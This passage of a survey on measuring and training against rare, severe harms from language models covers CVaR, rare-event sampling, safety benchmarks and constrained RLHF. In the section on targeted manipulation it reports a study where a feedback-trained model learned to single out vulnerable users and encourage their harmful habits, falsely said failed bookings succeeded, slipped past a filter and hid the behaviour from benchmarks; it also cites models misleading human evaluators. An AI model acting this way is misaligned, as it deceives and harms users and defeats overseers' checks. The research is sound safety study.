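With 30,000 users, the tail contains 300 people, and each harmed user lowers CVaR by about 1.67. The standard error of CVaR is about 2.9, a hundred times that of the ordinary average. But the gap between A and B is also about a hundred times larger on CVaR, so the noise affects the comparison less than the standard error suggests. A ranks first on CVaR whenever the sample includes at least one harmed user, which happens 95% of the time. B ranks first on the average, as it would with complete data, in about 92% of samples.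 The noise matters more to a developer who wants to know how bad the tail is or whether it meets a fixed limit.

Real scores vary even among unharmed users, who are all at the same level in version B. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of four open models' replies to 30,000 prompts each. Every pair of the three smaller models counted as equivalent in average toxicity. Only one of those pairs also counted as equivalent on CVaR at 90%, even though Zhou doubled the tolerance for CVaR. The other two pairs had similar CVaRs, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out a larger difference.

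### Making rare replies more common

Replies to a single prompt also vary by chance, so testers need to sample them repeatedly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Rico Angell and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply per request | 10,000 replies per request |
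|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shares a weakness with maximin, because a request counts the same whether it draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries or 5,000 times. A developer would rather know the probability of a harmful reply to each request, but estimating small probabilities by sampling alone takes thousands of replies per request.

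Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They begin by building an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add it to the activations while the model is writing. Harmful replies then become much more common. The researchers draw k replies from the unsafe version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful one:

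estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful replies x

Here p(x) is the original model's probability of writing reply x, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it once in five. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the reply appears about 100 times, each with a weight p(x)/q(x) of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's actual rate. Sampling the original model 500 times would miss the reply 95% of the time.

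In the experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two kinds of misbehaviour on harmless prompts, flattery and made-up facts, and the reduction in samples was largest where the behaviour was rarest. However, the brute-force estimates came from 10,000 replies per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those replies was harmful, so it did not directly check the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. An estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version seldom produces a kind of harm that the original model produces.

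The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial systems. It also needs an AI judge that can recognize the harmful replies. The savings of 10 to 20 times apply only to replies to a given prompt, and don't help a developer find the prompts or users for which harm is likely.

Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. The probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5 7B's estimated probability was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst of the 25 rewrites. Testing only one wording of a request could therefore miss a harm that some users would encounter almost half the time.

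### Extending the tail beyond the test

If F is the share of tested prompts with a risk at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n future prompts will exceed it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one tested prompt in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewritten requests to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%, but this was a fairly easy test because both groups came from the same set of rewrites.

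*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extends the trend in a small test set to deployments with billions of queries, which nobody could test directly. The forecasts depend on past queries being representative of future ones, and on the test set reaching far enough into the tail for the trend to continue. This kind of extrapolation would work badly on Version B. Nobody in it is between 500 and 1,001.1, so a sample that misses the 100 harmed users contains no gradual worsening to extrapolate from.

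A method called RareTrap estimates how often severe behaviour occurs across a whole distribution of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes how it works:

1. Send the model a set of random prompts and score how severe each reply is.
2. Keep the most severe share, such as a tenth.
3. Create variations of those prompts, and keep only the ones whose replies are at least as severe as the cut-off.
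4. Repeat with a higher cut-off until the replies reach the severity of interest.

If each round keeps a tenth, four rounds reach behaviour that has a probability of 1 in 10,000. RareTrap needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. It produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

It does need a graded score, though, because a pass/fail scale has no most severe tenth to keep until the search has already found failures. The two behaviours in the experiments, excessively long replies and endless repetition, are easy to grade, but the harm they do is mostly wasted computing power. The prompts were also artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, so the probabilities allow fair comparisons between models but don't show how often users would see these behaviours.

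### CVaR over prompts

Zhou notes that almost every language model benchmark reports an average. SHARP, by Abhishek and colleagues, is an exception because its main score is CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The method has to combine the judges' ratings, and then the four kinds of harm, before it averages over prompts.

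For each kind of harm, the judges' scores x₁, x₂ and x₃, which run from 0 to 1, become

0.2 × ln[(e^(x₁/0.2) + e^(x₂/0.2) + e^(x₃/0.2)) / 3]

This rule gives a score between the average and the maximum. If two judges give 0 and one gives 1, the result is 0.78, compared with an average of 0.33, so one judge's high score has a large influence.

The four results b, f, e and k then give a total harm score of

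H = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k)

A reply that scores 0.5 on all four gets 0.94, while a reply that scores 0.9 on one and 0 on the others gets 0.90. Several moderate faults can therefore outrank one severe fault. Critics of the utilitarian sum object to the same kind of trade between people. Finally, SHARP converts H to −ln(1 − H), which has practically no upper limit, and averages the result over about the 45 worst prompts. The table shows seven of the eleven models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

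| Model | Average | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same average, but Claude's CVaR is 8% higher. They are the only two of the eleven models that swap ranks when CVaR replaces the average. The abstract mentions models with similar averages and more than twofold differences in tail exposure, but no such pair appears in the main results. In relative terms, the models differ more in their averages, where the highest is about 14 times the lowest, than in CVaR, where it is five times the lowest.

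Abhishek and colleagues recommend using CVaR to exclude models above a chosen limit instead of ranking them all. That is sensible, because about a fifth of the pairs of models, mostly neighbours in the ranking, were too close to separate statistically. But on these data, a limit of 4 on CVaR would admit the same five models as a limit of 0.6 on the average. SHARP shows that a tail score for language models is practical, but gives little evidence that using one would change which model a developer chooses.

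One reason may be that the prompts were all chosen to be difficult. A model that handles sensitive questions badly will probably do so often enough to raise its average as well as its CVaR. Version B's harm, by contrast, is severe but so rare that it hardly affects the average. SHARP also takes only one reply per prompt, so it would usually miss the one-in-10,000 replies that Angell and colleagues looked for.

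Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as ordinal, so a higher score is worse but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. This creates another difficulty for CVaR, which averages the scores and therefore depends on those distances. Switching to an equally good ordinal scale could change how two models rank.

### Prompts are not people

SHARP's tail consists of prompts, whereas the rules for combining harms apply to people. The 45 worst prompts make up 5% of the 901 the researchers chose, but real users may send questions like them far more or far less often. CVaR guarantees that no group above a certain size fares worse on average than the tail, but here the groups are sets of 46 or more prompts. A large group of users could still send mostly the worst kinds of prompt.

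Estimating harm to people from a model's results on prompts would require knowing who sends which prompts and what each reply does to them. A bad answer about a stereotype may annoy one reader but lead another, who is screening job applicants, to reject someone who never used the model. Some harms, including those involving mental health, may build up over a long conversation, which a test of single replies can't detect.

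A developer could get closer by sampling users instead of prompts, scoring everything that happens to each user over a month, and computing CVaR over those totals. This would cost much more and raise obvious privacy problems. The sampling limit would also apply in full again, because a good chance of seeing one person harmed by version B would require scoring six million replies, 200 for each of 30,000 users.

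### Apparent differences in the tail

Zhou focuses mainly on the tail index, a statistic that describes how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. If the index is near zero, extreme values become rarer exponentially. If it is positive, they become rarer more slowly, and if it is negative, they stop at a maximum. Two models could have the same average and the same CVaR but different tail indices, so one might occasionally do much worse than the other ever does.

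To guard against false findings, Zhou fixed five checks in advance. Two require the models to have nearly equal averages and CVaRs, so that a difference in tail index would add information. The other three cover sample size, the fit of the statistical model and the stability of the result, and each caught a result that looked publishable.

- **Too few samples.** In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. Only 100 replies were in the tail. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.
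- **Scores with a ceiling.** The toxicity classifier gives scores between 0 and 1, and very toxic replies pile up near 1. Three quite different replies (a fictional threat, a sports rant and a quoted argument) scored within 0.003 of each other. The pile-up made the tails look heavy at one threshold and, for one model, sharply bounded at another. On a logarithmic scale without a ceiling, the tail indices were close to zero.
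- **Choosing the threshold afterwards.** Out of five definitions of the tail, one showed a clear difference between two models. The difference disappeared when Zhou moved the threshold slightly.

For the sample-size check, each model needs about 15.7/d² replies in the tail to detect a difference d between two tail indices near zero. A difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 tail replies per model, or 31,400 prompts if the tail is the worst 5%. A difference of 0.05 requires four times as many. A standard test of fit cannot replace this check, since all the pilot results passed one.

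After the checks, Zhou found no reliable difference in tail index between any two of the four models. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because only one pair was similar enough in average and CVaR to qualify. That pair's tail indices differed by 0.095, just under Zhou's minimum of 0.1, and the checks would have detected a true difference of 0.1 less than half the time.

CVaR is easier to estimate than a tail index but has similar problems. When the score caps changes at 5 units in either direction, CVaR ranks B first at a tail share of 1% and A first at 0.5%, so someone who chose the tail share after seeing the results could defend either release. SHARP's rankings, however, changed little whether the tail was 10%, 5% or 2.5% of prompts.

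### Errors outside the tail

A developer who tunes a model to do well on a tail score may make it worse elsewhere. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, studied this for calibration, which means that events a model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They start from the identity

CVaR = average loss + α × (average loss in the tail − average loss outside it)

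where α is the share of cases outside the tail, such as 0.95. The loss outside the tail has a minus sign, and they conclude that minimizing CVaR improves calibration in the tail at the expense of calibration elsewhere.

The formula supports only the weaker conclusion that minimizing CVaR does not reward accuracy on cases outside the tail. The overall average includes those cases with weight α, so the two terms cancel and the cases get no weight. The model need not get worse on them, however. In the researchers' simulation of a rare disease, training on CVaR instead of the average reduced calibration error from 6.4% to 3.7% overall, and from 21.1% to 7.5% among patients with the disease. The possibility of a trade-off is still a good reason to report the average alongside any tail score.

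### Whether a standard benchmark weights severity

*AILuminate* (2025) introduces a widely used safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. A group of AI evaluators marks each reply as violating or not violating a written standard, and the score is

violating replies / all replies × 100%

Severity has no effect on this score. The prompts are spread evenly over the types of hazard, so a reply that breaks the rules on intellectual property counts as much in the overall grade as one that breaks the rules on suicide and self-harm. Separate grades for each hazard show which kinds of rules a model breaks, but within each hazard a slightly careless reply still counts the same as a disastrous one.

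The top grade, "Excellent", requires at most 0.1% violating replies. A model that gave a catastrophic answer to one prompt in 10,000 would qualify with a score of 0.01%, while a model that gave mildly objectionable answers to two prompts in 1,000 would not. The benchmark's designers list a graded scale as a possible improvement, and they note that a benchmark can fail by having too few prompts to identify rare critical events. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer standard that rates replies on two scales, but it still turns the ratings into a verdict of violating or non-violating.

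Even with severity weights, rare failures would be hard to measure this way. Evaluator error was the largest source of uncertainty the designers observed. They tuned the evaluators to miss as few violations as possible, so the evaluators flag many acceptable replies. At a true violation rate of one in 10,000, false alarms would probably outnumber real violations, and people would have to check the flagged replies before computing a meaningful tail score.

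### Measuring concentration in incident reports

Databases of AI incidents record harms that have already happened, so using them avoids having to guess which prompts matter. Two recent studies analyse these databases with tools from the economics of inequality. A Lorenz curve shows the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on up to the whole population. The Gini index summarizes the curve as a number that is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all the income.

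The same index could describe how harm is spread over users. In version B, 100 people bear all the losses, so the Gini index of losses is 0.9999. If all million users shared the same total loss equally, the index would be 0. It would still be 0.9999 if each of the 100 people lost 5 units instead of 500, so readers also need the total loss.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) adapted these tools to data that only rank severity. It used 816 expert annotations of incidents from the public AIAAIC repository. Each affected group, such as workers, investors or vulnerable people, has a severity rank, which is applied to every annotation involving that group. A death and an inconvenience therefore count the same if they affect the same group. For each type of harm, the metric is the area under a curve that plots severity rank against the cumulative share of annotations. Political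 and physical harms scored highest.

The area simplifies to

(average rank − ½) / number of ranks

so the metric is really an average. With three ranks, a type of harm whose incidents are all in the middle scores 0.5, and so does one whose incidents are split evenly between the mildest and the most severe. For anyone concerned about rare disasters, this is the distinction that matters most.

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) applied the same metric to 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of ten kinds of harm in each incident. Malicious content scored highest for direct harm, and physical harm came seventh. They then computed two Gini indices for how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five positive severity levels. One index exactly reverses the direct harm ranking, with environmental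 harm first and malicious content last, and the other reverses it almost exactly.

This reversal happens because the new indices are high when most incidents have the same rating, whichever rating that is. Environmental harm scores 0.4612 on one of them, close to the 0.4619 that a category would score if all its incidents had the same rating. Nearly all its ratings are 1, the lowest positive level, but the index would be just as high if they were all 5. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, prevalence or number of people affected. They still suggest that the indices can help identify categories that need more attention, but on these data that would direct attention to the harms with the mildest ratings.

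Neither study shows how harm is concentrated among people. Vei and colleagues count annotations, and several experts may annotate the same incident. They mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a faulty system wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A database could list that as one incident, just like a case with a single victim. Reporting also depends on what journalists and contributors notice, and they might never connect 100 separate harms from one software update. The MIT data include fields for the number of people affected, but neither the severity metric nor the Gini indices use them. Combining those fields with the severity ratings would better show who bears the harm, at least for reported incidents.

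## Experiments that train models on average, worst-group and tail scores

RLHF maximizes an average, but it averages learned rewards, and these can rank outcomes differently from average well-being. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer fits a reward r to their choices by assuming that someone prefers reply a to reply b with probability

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. Training then raises the language model's average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

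### What a reward learned from comparisons records

Suppose each of the million users compared version A with version B and chose whichever was better for them. B would win 999,900 comparisons and lose 100. The fitted reward for B would exceed the reward for A by ln(9,999), or about 9.2. The gap would be the same whether the 100 users who chose A would lose one unit each under B or everything they had.

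Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with more than two options, a reward learned from pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. Each person in effect contributes the reply's percentile position in their own ranking. That position carries some information about intensity, because a reply that someone ranks below fifty others is probably worse for them than one they rank below two. But the count works like a capped score. Because a percentile can't fall below zero, one hundred users in a million can lower a reply's Borda count by at most 0.0001, however severely they are harmed.

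Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on the comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. The majority gains slightly, while students who needed the information may not learn how they could afford college. Mentioning the grants would produce higher average utility.

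Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited samples. In the running example, B has the higher average if the 100 users end at 999 under version B, and A does if they end at 0. Both cases produce exactly the same million choices, so no method can tell from the choices which version has the higher average.

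In practice people don't choose so consistently. Someone who barely cares may answer almost at random, while someone with a lot at stake nearly always gives the same answer, so how often someone makes the same choice contains information about how strongly they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much of this information remains when people's choices are pooled. They assume each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, which run from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how reliably choices follow utility.

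If we divide the levels in the running example by 1,000 and set β to 5, a user who would lose 501 units under B chooses A about 92% of the time. A user who would lose everything chooses A about 99% of the time, so doubling the loss adds only seven percentage points. B would win most comparisons until 295 users fell to 500, whereas the average would favour A with only 200 such users. If those users fell to 0 instead, it would take 254 of them for A to win most comparisons and 100 for the average to favour A.

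Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion, which divides the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a method delivers in the worst case. When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so in some populations even the best method achieves only about 40% of the highest possible average. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no rival would beat in most comparisons, reaches this bound. For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about twice as high. When training must also keep the model close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit at all, depending on how the developer picks the comparison pairs.

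These are worst cases, and RLHF may do much better on real populations. But they show that RLHF can fail to maximize the average, so utilitarians have reason to object to it, as do critics who think maximizing the average is the wrong goal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on all the choices ranked the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving. A version of the new method that compared replies by the 1st percentile of their estimated scores did so for 13.4%. On ordinary prompts, this version picked the more helpful reply 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

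However, disagreement between two large sets of labels is easier to detect than harm to a few people. The 1st percentile is a value at risk, so an objection from one person in 10,000 would not change it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the opposite error, giving full weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

In the college example, the students who lose out would at least vote against the change. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people a model harms give it good ratings.

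They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated its messages in the users' place, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which companies can collect from users for free. There were four settings:

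- Users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs, as they might with a therapist.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model began behaving badly within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political opinions.

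Williams and colleagues recognized that real users of a therapy chatbot would not all reward such behaviour, so they split the simulated users into two groups. Some had a background that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings when it encouraged a harmful habit. The others had a background that suggested independence, and they rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful habits, while it behaved normally with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users fell. It also occurred when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible, since other differences in background worked as cues.

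The harm raises the average because the victims themselves rate it highly. Unlike in version B, nobody else gains from it, since the other 98% get the same good advice either way. Replacing the average with maximin or CVaR would not remove the incentive to cause the harm, because the victims' ratings would not be among the worst. The problem is the scale, which records satisfaction in the moment instead of what happens to the person.

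The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. One was to mix standard safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's results on safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a simple instruction, a longer list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no variant was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. In the therapy setting, the filter could recognize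 most openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones the filter had let through.

With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, whose prompts lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer could look for this behaviour in the training conversations, but outside testers don't have those. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

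All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what the vulnerable ones would reward and gave their backgrounds a recognizable cue. The study therefore shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small group, but not how large such a group is among real users or how easily a model could identify it. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Wen and colleagues' results support the general mechanism with real people, though in lower-stakes settings. They are weaker evidence about targeting, because a model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will rate it.

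### Training for the worst-off group

In 2019, before chatbots became common, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues proposed Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) to protect minority groups in training. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples. Group DRO applies maximin to groups by minimizing the average error of whichever group currently has the highest.

In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) place this method in a larger family. Methods in this family measure a model's error after an imagined adversary shifts weight between groups to make that error as large as possible. Letting the adversary put all the weight on one group gives Group DRO. Capping each group at 1/α times its normal weight gives CVaR over the worst share α. Each group can even be a single example, so nobody has to define the groups.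 But the theory assumes that every group appears in the training data.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-group idea to language models. Their method chooses the model that maximizes

the lowest group's average reward − a penalty for drifting from the original model

The motivation for the method is a theorem about ordinary RLHF. For each group, the theorem compares the shared model with one trained only on that group's preferences, scoring both by the group's own reward. The shared model's score is lower by at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are.

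The bound is less informative about very small groups than it might seem, because 1 − η rises only from 0.8 to 0.9999 when a group shrinks from 20% of the feedback to 0.01%. The benchmark is also hard to meet, since no shared model could match every group's ideal if the groups want incompatible things.

A developer usually has no list of groups with different preferences, so the method infers them:

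1. Choose the number of groups, and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward, train the language model to improve that group's reward, and repeat.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short.

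A larger experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 playing the users. As the ratio between the two groups rose to ten to one, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70.4% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, first by the larger group's standards and then by the smaller group's.

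| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the unbalanced single reward by 10 to 15 points for the smaller group and did no worse for the larger one. But its groups came from an evenly split set of 60 users, so the middle row is probably the fairer comparison. In that row, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the smaller group is 2 to 8 points, which could easily be chance with only 50 test questions.

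The method also has a problem because maximin requires reward levels that are comparable across groups, while preference comparisons determine a reward only up to an additive constant. If we add 10 to every reward for one group, the model predicts the same choices, but that group now looks 10 points better off. Someone therefore has to decide where each group's zero lies before maximin can meaningfully identify the lowest group.

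Inferred groups are unlikely to help the 100 users in version B. These users make up 0.01% of the population, compared with about 9% for the smallest group in these experiments, and may have nothing in common except the harm. If they end up in a large cluster, the method averages their losses with those of everyone else in it before taking the minimum, which hides the harm.

Serving different replies to different people could avoid the trade-off, since a developer could in principle give version A to the 100 and version B to everyone else. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this with groups that the developer names in advance, which may overlap. The method limits how far each group's average utility can fall below what the best single policy for that group would achieve, and the limit holds for all groups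 at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion, which measures this shortfall, was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

The number of comparisons this requires is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users, so a group of one user in 10,000 needs about a hundred times as many as a group of one in 100. The developer also needs to be able to tell which group each user belongs to. Williams and colleagues' model used this same ability to find the users it harmed, so whether personalization protects vulnerable users depends on what the reward measures.

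### Safe RLHF and the average cost

Instead of protecting groups of people, a developer can limit harmful replies. Josef Dai and colleagues took this approach in *Safe RLHF* (2023), which separates helpfulness from harm. A reward model r scores how helpful a reply is, a cost model c scores how harmful it is, and training solves

maximize the average of r, subject to the average of c ≤ a limit

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model also applies. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from people's judgments of which of two replies is safer and from their labels of each reply as safe or unsafe. Training pushes the cost model towards giving unsafe replies positive costs and safe replies negative costs.

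Because the limit applies to the average, many harmless replies can offset a severely harmful one. Suppose the limit is zero, 9,999 replies have a cost of −1, and one has a cost of 5,000. The average is about −0.5, so the model meets the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation".

It is harder to defend than the trade in version B, where the majority at least gains something. When the cost of a safe reply falls from −1 to −2, the user may not benefit at all, because the reply was already harmless, but the extra point can offset someone else's harm.

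Several later methods still limit average harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical check that the expected cost is very probably within the limit. This reduces the risk of being misled by a small sample, but low costs on some replies can still offset high costs on others. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and choose among its replies by the score r − λc, where r measures helpfulness, c measures harm, and λ is the penalty per unit of harm. The method sets λ so that the expected cost meets the limit, but a reply that is helpful enough can still outweigh its harm penalty and be chosen.

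Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They acknowledge that this enforces safety in expectation, and they reject a limit on every reply because it would make training brittle. As a middle option, a developer could replace each negative cost with zero before averaging, so that safe replies could not offset harmful ones. The average in the example would then be 0.5, and the model would fail a limit of zero. Even then, one reply with a cost of 5,000 would count the same as 5,000 replies with a cost of 1.

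### RAD and the whole distribution of costs

Giving the worst replies more weight requires a different objective. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the average reward in RLHF with CVaR. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), their version maximizes the average reward over the worst share of responses. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues keep the separate cost model from Safe RLHF but constrain the distribution of costs instead of its average. They call their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

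RAD starts from a reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. Let Q_ref(q) be the cost at percentile q of the reference model's replies, and let Q_new(q) be the same for the new model, the one being trained. The new model is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if Q_new(q) is no higher than Q_ref(q) at every percentile. For example, its median cost and its 99th-percentile cost must both be no higher than the reference model's.

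Two models can each be better at some percentiles, so RAD turns this condition into a number:

D = the average over all q of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0)

Training maximizes helpfulness subject to D being at least some target κ.

The formula counts reductions in cost but ignores increases. Suppose κ is 10, and the new model lowers the cost by 11 at 99% of percentiles but raises it by 1,000 in the worst 1%. D is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, so the model meets the target. Its average cost falls by only 0.89, so it would fail a Safe RLHF limit that required a reduction of 10. Any model that lowers the average cost by κ also has a D of at least κ. With equal weights, RAD's constraint as written is therefore weaker than the one it replaces.

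Chittepu and colleagues note that D guarantees an improvement of κ only if the deteriorations vanish, because the reduction in average cost equals D minus the corresponding average of all deteriorations. They report that the deteriorations typically approached zero as their training runs went on, but the constraint does not enforce this.

RAD then multiplies the improvement at each percentile by a weight w(q) before averaging, and the choice of weights determines the spectral risk measure. A weight of 10 on the worst 10% of replies and zero elsewhere gives CVaR at 90%. The weights w(q) = 2q rise linearly and match the standard Gini weights for a large population. If no percentile gets worse, meeting the weighted target lowers the corresponding risk measure by at least κ.

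To train the model, the researchers sample replies, score them with the cost model, and sort the scores to estimate the percentiles. They compare the two sorted lists using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. A smoothing term lets them calculate how a small change in each percentile would affect D. Each reply then gets its helpfulness reward plus a bonus for every percentile mark that its cost doesn't exceed.

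The bonus depends only on which marks a reply stays below, not on how far it exceeds the others. A reply just above the highest mark gets the same bonus as one a thousand times worse, so some information about severity is lost during training even if the cost model measures severity perfectly.

### RAD's results on BeaverTails and HarmBench

The experiments used the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. Chittepu and colleagues trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harm, and used the same reward and cost models for RAD and Safe RLHF. They set κ to 10 for RAD and the cost limit to −10 for Safe RLHF. These settings are comparable because the reference model's average cost was about zero. They ran each method three times.

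They first tested the models on held-out BeaverTails prompts, using the cost model to classify replies as safe or unsafe. They then tested them on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training, and asked GPT-4o-mini which of two replies was less harmful. The table shows five of the seven weightings. The HarmBench column gives wins and losses against Safe RLHF, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

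| Method | Weight on the very worst replies | Safe replies, BeaverTails | HarmBench, wins / losses | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 55% | 11.5% / 68.1% | Lower |
| Safe RLHF | 1 | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 1 | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% | Similar |
| RAD, linear | 2 | 94% | 34.2% / 28.9% | Lower |
| RAD, power | 3 | 96% | 30.4% / 20.7% | Similar |
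| RAD, exponential | 3.2 | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% | Similar |
| RAD, CVaR at 90% | 10 | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% | Lower |

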